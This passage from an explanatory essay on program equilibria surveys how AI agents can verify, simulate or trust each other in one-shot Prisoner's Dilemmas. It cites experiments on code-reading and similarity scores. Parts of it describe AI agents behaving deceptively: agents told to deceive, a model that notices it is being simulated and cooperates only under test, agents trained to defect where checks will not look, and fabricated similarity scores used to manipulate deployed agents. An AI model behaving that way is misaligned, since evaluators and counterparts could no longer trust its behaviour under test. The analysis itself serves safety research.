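A can avoid proofs about its network by committing to an ordinary program that uses the network's output only as advice. Oesterheld's example in the interview is a charity that uses an AI system to decide how much to give to other charities, and publishes the code that makes the decision. If the code is short, others can prove things about it, as they can about DUPOC.

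The network can also write a program that plays the game without it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can do this by having Kimi K2 write Python programs that receive the counterpart's code and play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. After each match, each side saw the other's program and wrote a new one, ten times in all. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped.

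The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and they exploited the honest ones only moderately. But this result is weak evidence about the one-shot game, because the programs came to rely on repetition, which helps even players who can't read each other's code. They examined their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. Over time they also became simpler and came to resemble tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

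The results also varied between games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-honest population and an all-deceptive one were both stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player, the pure payoff maximisers took over.

A program that uses a network to decide whether to trust its counterpart needs the network to read code well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether models could predict, for each of 239 human-written programs, if it would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the class names hidden, and 84% with every name in the code replaced by a meaningless string. Newer models may well do better. An error rate of 12% to 16% would be tolerable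 with the usual payoffs but far too high if S is −1000. Nobody wrote these programs to fool a language model, so the error rate could be much higher against a defector designed to do so.

Simple checks have failed before. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched the counterpart's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

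Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not formally verify any of the programs. Duclaux and colleagues' AI agents proved in Lean how small programs play against each other, which suggests that language models could supply these proofs too. One model could write a program for A, and another could prove that the program is unexploitable.

If A's program requires a proof about the counterpart in addition to consulting the network, like the DUPOC-style wrapper described earlier, nobody can exploit A, but A misses the chance to cooperate with cooperators that come without a proof. If the program relies on the network's output alone, A can cooperate with many more counterparts, but a defector that fools the network gets a payoff of 5.

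Even then, a short program can limit the damage. Suppose A's agent controls a bank account, and the program refuses any payment that could leave A with less than −3. Proving this limit doesn't involve the network. If the other payoffs stay the same, the highest acceptable chance of betrayal rises from 0.2% to about 33%. This may be the most practical use of such programs, because weak evidence about the network is then enough.

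### Running the counterpart

Instead of looking for a proof, an agent can run its counterpart. The problem, as before, is that two such agents never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved it with a small chance of cooperating outright:

```
GroundedFairBot(counterpart):
    with probability ε:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run counterpart on the text of GroundedFairBot
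        make the same move
```

When two copies meet, each simulation has a chance ε of being the last. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, with the simulation in place of the previous round.

GroundedFairBot is not unexploitable, since a defector gets 5 with probability ε. The guarantee is only that defecting doesn't pay on average. For payoffs with T = 4, Oesterheld showed that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium for any ε up to 2/3. With the usual T = 5, ε can be at most 1/3, because the program has to catch occasional defection with probability 2/3. A smaller ε gives better protection but needs longer chains:

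| ε | Average number of programs in a chain | Defector's average payoff | GroundedFairBot's average payoff against a defector | The same if S = −1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.9 | −99.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.04 | 0.99 | −9.01 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.004 | 0.999 | −0.001 |

The last column matters if some counterparts are faulty or malicious, since they may defect even when defecting doesn't benefit them. The chains matter if running a program is slow. If each program spends a minute querying a network, a chain of 100 programs takes 100 minutes.

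This approach suits neural networks, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives as a reason to study it. A language model can read GroundedFairBot's few lines of code, and GroundedFairBot only has to run the model once to get the model's move, so nobody has to bound anything inside the model. GroundedFairBot is also the simulating program mentioned earlier that cooperates with DUPOC. Its code makes it easy to prove that it cooperates if DUPOC does, as Löb's argument requires.

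The runs are reliable only if the simulated agent is the one that B deploys and behaves in the simulation as it will in the game. In the mathematical model this is automatic, because a program receives the same input either way. A deployed language model may have a clock, internet access or a record of earlier messages, and any of these could reveal that it is in a simulation. Duclaux and colleagues connect this problem to evaluation awareness, the concern that AI systems recognise when someone is testing them. A player whose agent cooperates in simulations and defects in the game gets the full payoff of 5, as if there were no check.

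A single run also shows only one move. If cooperating means behaving well in many situations, B can train an agent to defect in the ones that A is unlikely to simulate, and any set of tests has the same weakness.

With three or more players, GroundedFairBot can run forever even if every simulation is accurate. If each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, which is almost two for small ε, so the number of simulations can keep growing. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* fixes this by giving all programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. Each program then simulates everyone at every shallower level, as if replaying the earlier rounds of a repeated game. If the programs store results instead of recomputing them, the average running time is finite. With this design, simulation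 can support any payoffs the players can jointly produce, as long as each player gets more than their threat point.

Without shared random numbers, a defector can gain by randomising. The paper illustrates this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4. Each of the other two programs runs its own simulations, which independently show a defection with probability 3/4, and hires a lawyer if they do.

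- With probability 9/16, both hire a lawyer and the first pirate gets 9.
- With probability 7/16, at most one does, and the first pirate gets 13 on average.

The average is 10.75, more than 10. If the other two respond by defecting instead, the first pirate still gets about 10.66. But the other two often fail to respond together. Shared random numbers solve this problem because both then see the same simulations. The programs can also punish anyone who uses private random numbers. A neutral operator who runs the agents could supply the shared numbers.

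### Relying on similarity

Running a counterpart requires access to it, which developers may not want to give. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies agents that see only one number, which measures how differently the two agents decide whether to cooperate. Each agent cooperates if the number is at or below a threshold its developer chose.

In one example, the payoffs are R = 3, T = 4, P = 1 and S = 0. The number each agent sees is the difference between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose A lowers its threshold by a small amount δ to defect more often. The difference is now δ, so A's agent defects with probability 2δ, half of it from the lower threshold and half from the higher number. B's agent also sees a higher number and defects with probability δ. A gains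 1 × 2δ from its own defections and loses 3 × δ from B's, so lowering the threshold leaves A worse off.

The paper also proves that, with a suitable measure of difference, such agents can reach any outcome that gives each player at least their threat point. The measure in the proof is 0 if both players submit the agreed policies and 1 otherwise, so whoever computes it must do the check that CliqueBot does by comparing files. The theorem therefore shows that agents can reach these outcomes with very little information if they can trust it completely.

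Cooperation of this kind doesn't arise easily through learning. When two networks started out random and each learned the best reply to the other, they generally ended in mutual defection. They reached partial cooperation when they had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents.

Duclaux and colleagues measured how much information agents need about each other to cooperate. Each player submitted one of eight programs and received a signal about which one the other had submitted. A program cooperated if the signal implied a probability of at least α that the counterpart was one it would cooperate with. For α = 0.5 and a signal based on behaviour, full cooperation became an equilibrium once the signal removed 14% of the uncertainty about the counterpart. For α = 0.8 the figure was 48%, and for α = 1 the signal had to identify the counterpart exactly.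 Partial information can therefore be enough for players who accept some risk, but a player with S = −1000 would want α to be at least 0.998, which is close to full transparency. The eight programs were also fixed in advance, so nobody could design a new one to produce a misleading signal.

Some language models already cooperate more when told that their counterpart is similar to them. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a score from 0% to 100% for their similarity to their counterpart and had them play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated once the score reached a threshold between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and less often above that.

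Some of the models reasoned that a similar counterpart would probably make the same choice. If B's agent will match A's switch to defection with probability b, A gains nothing by switching when b is at least (T − R)/(T − P), the same formula as for detection. In the threshold example, however, A's change of policy alters the number that B's agent sees, whereas in this experiment the score was fixed before the models moved, so defecting could not change what the counterpart did. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether a mere correlation between two choices is a reason to cooperate. It is under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory, so an agent that follows causal decision theory defects at any score.

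The models were also poor at judging whether the similarity score was meaningful. In some trials, Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only two of the five models in this test recognised that such a score was meaningless, and even those two cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%. Models that rated similarity themselves, by reading each other's answers and reasoning, gave high ratings even on a difficult exam where their answers seldom agreed.

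Similarity therefore gives the weakest assurance, because an agent that relies on it has no evidence about what this counterpart will do in this game, only that the two have something in common. A defector could train an agent to give the same answers as A's on whatever questions determine the score, and to defect in the game itself. Against the six models that cooperate fully at high scores, that agent would get the temptation payoff every time. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could also manipulate deployed agents with fabricated scores, which wouldn't require training a similar agent.
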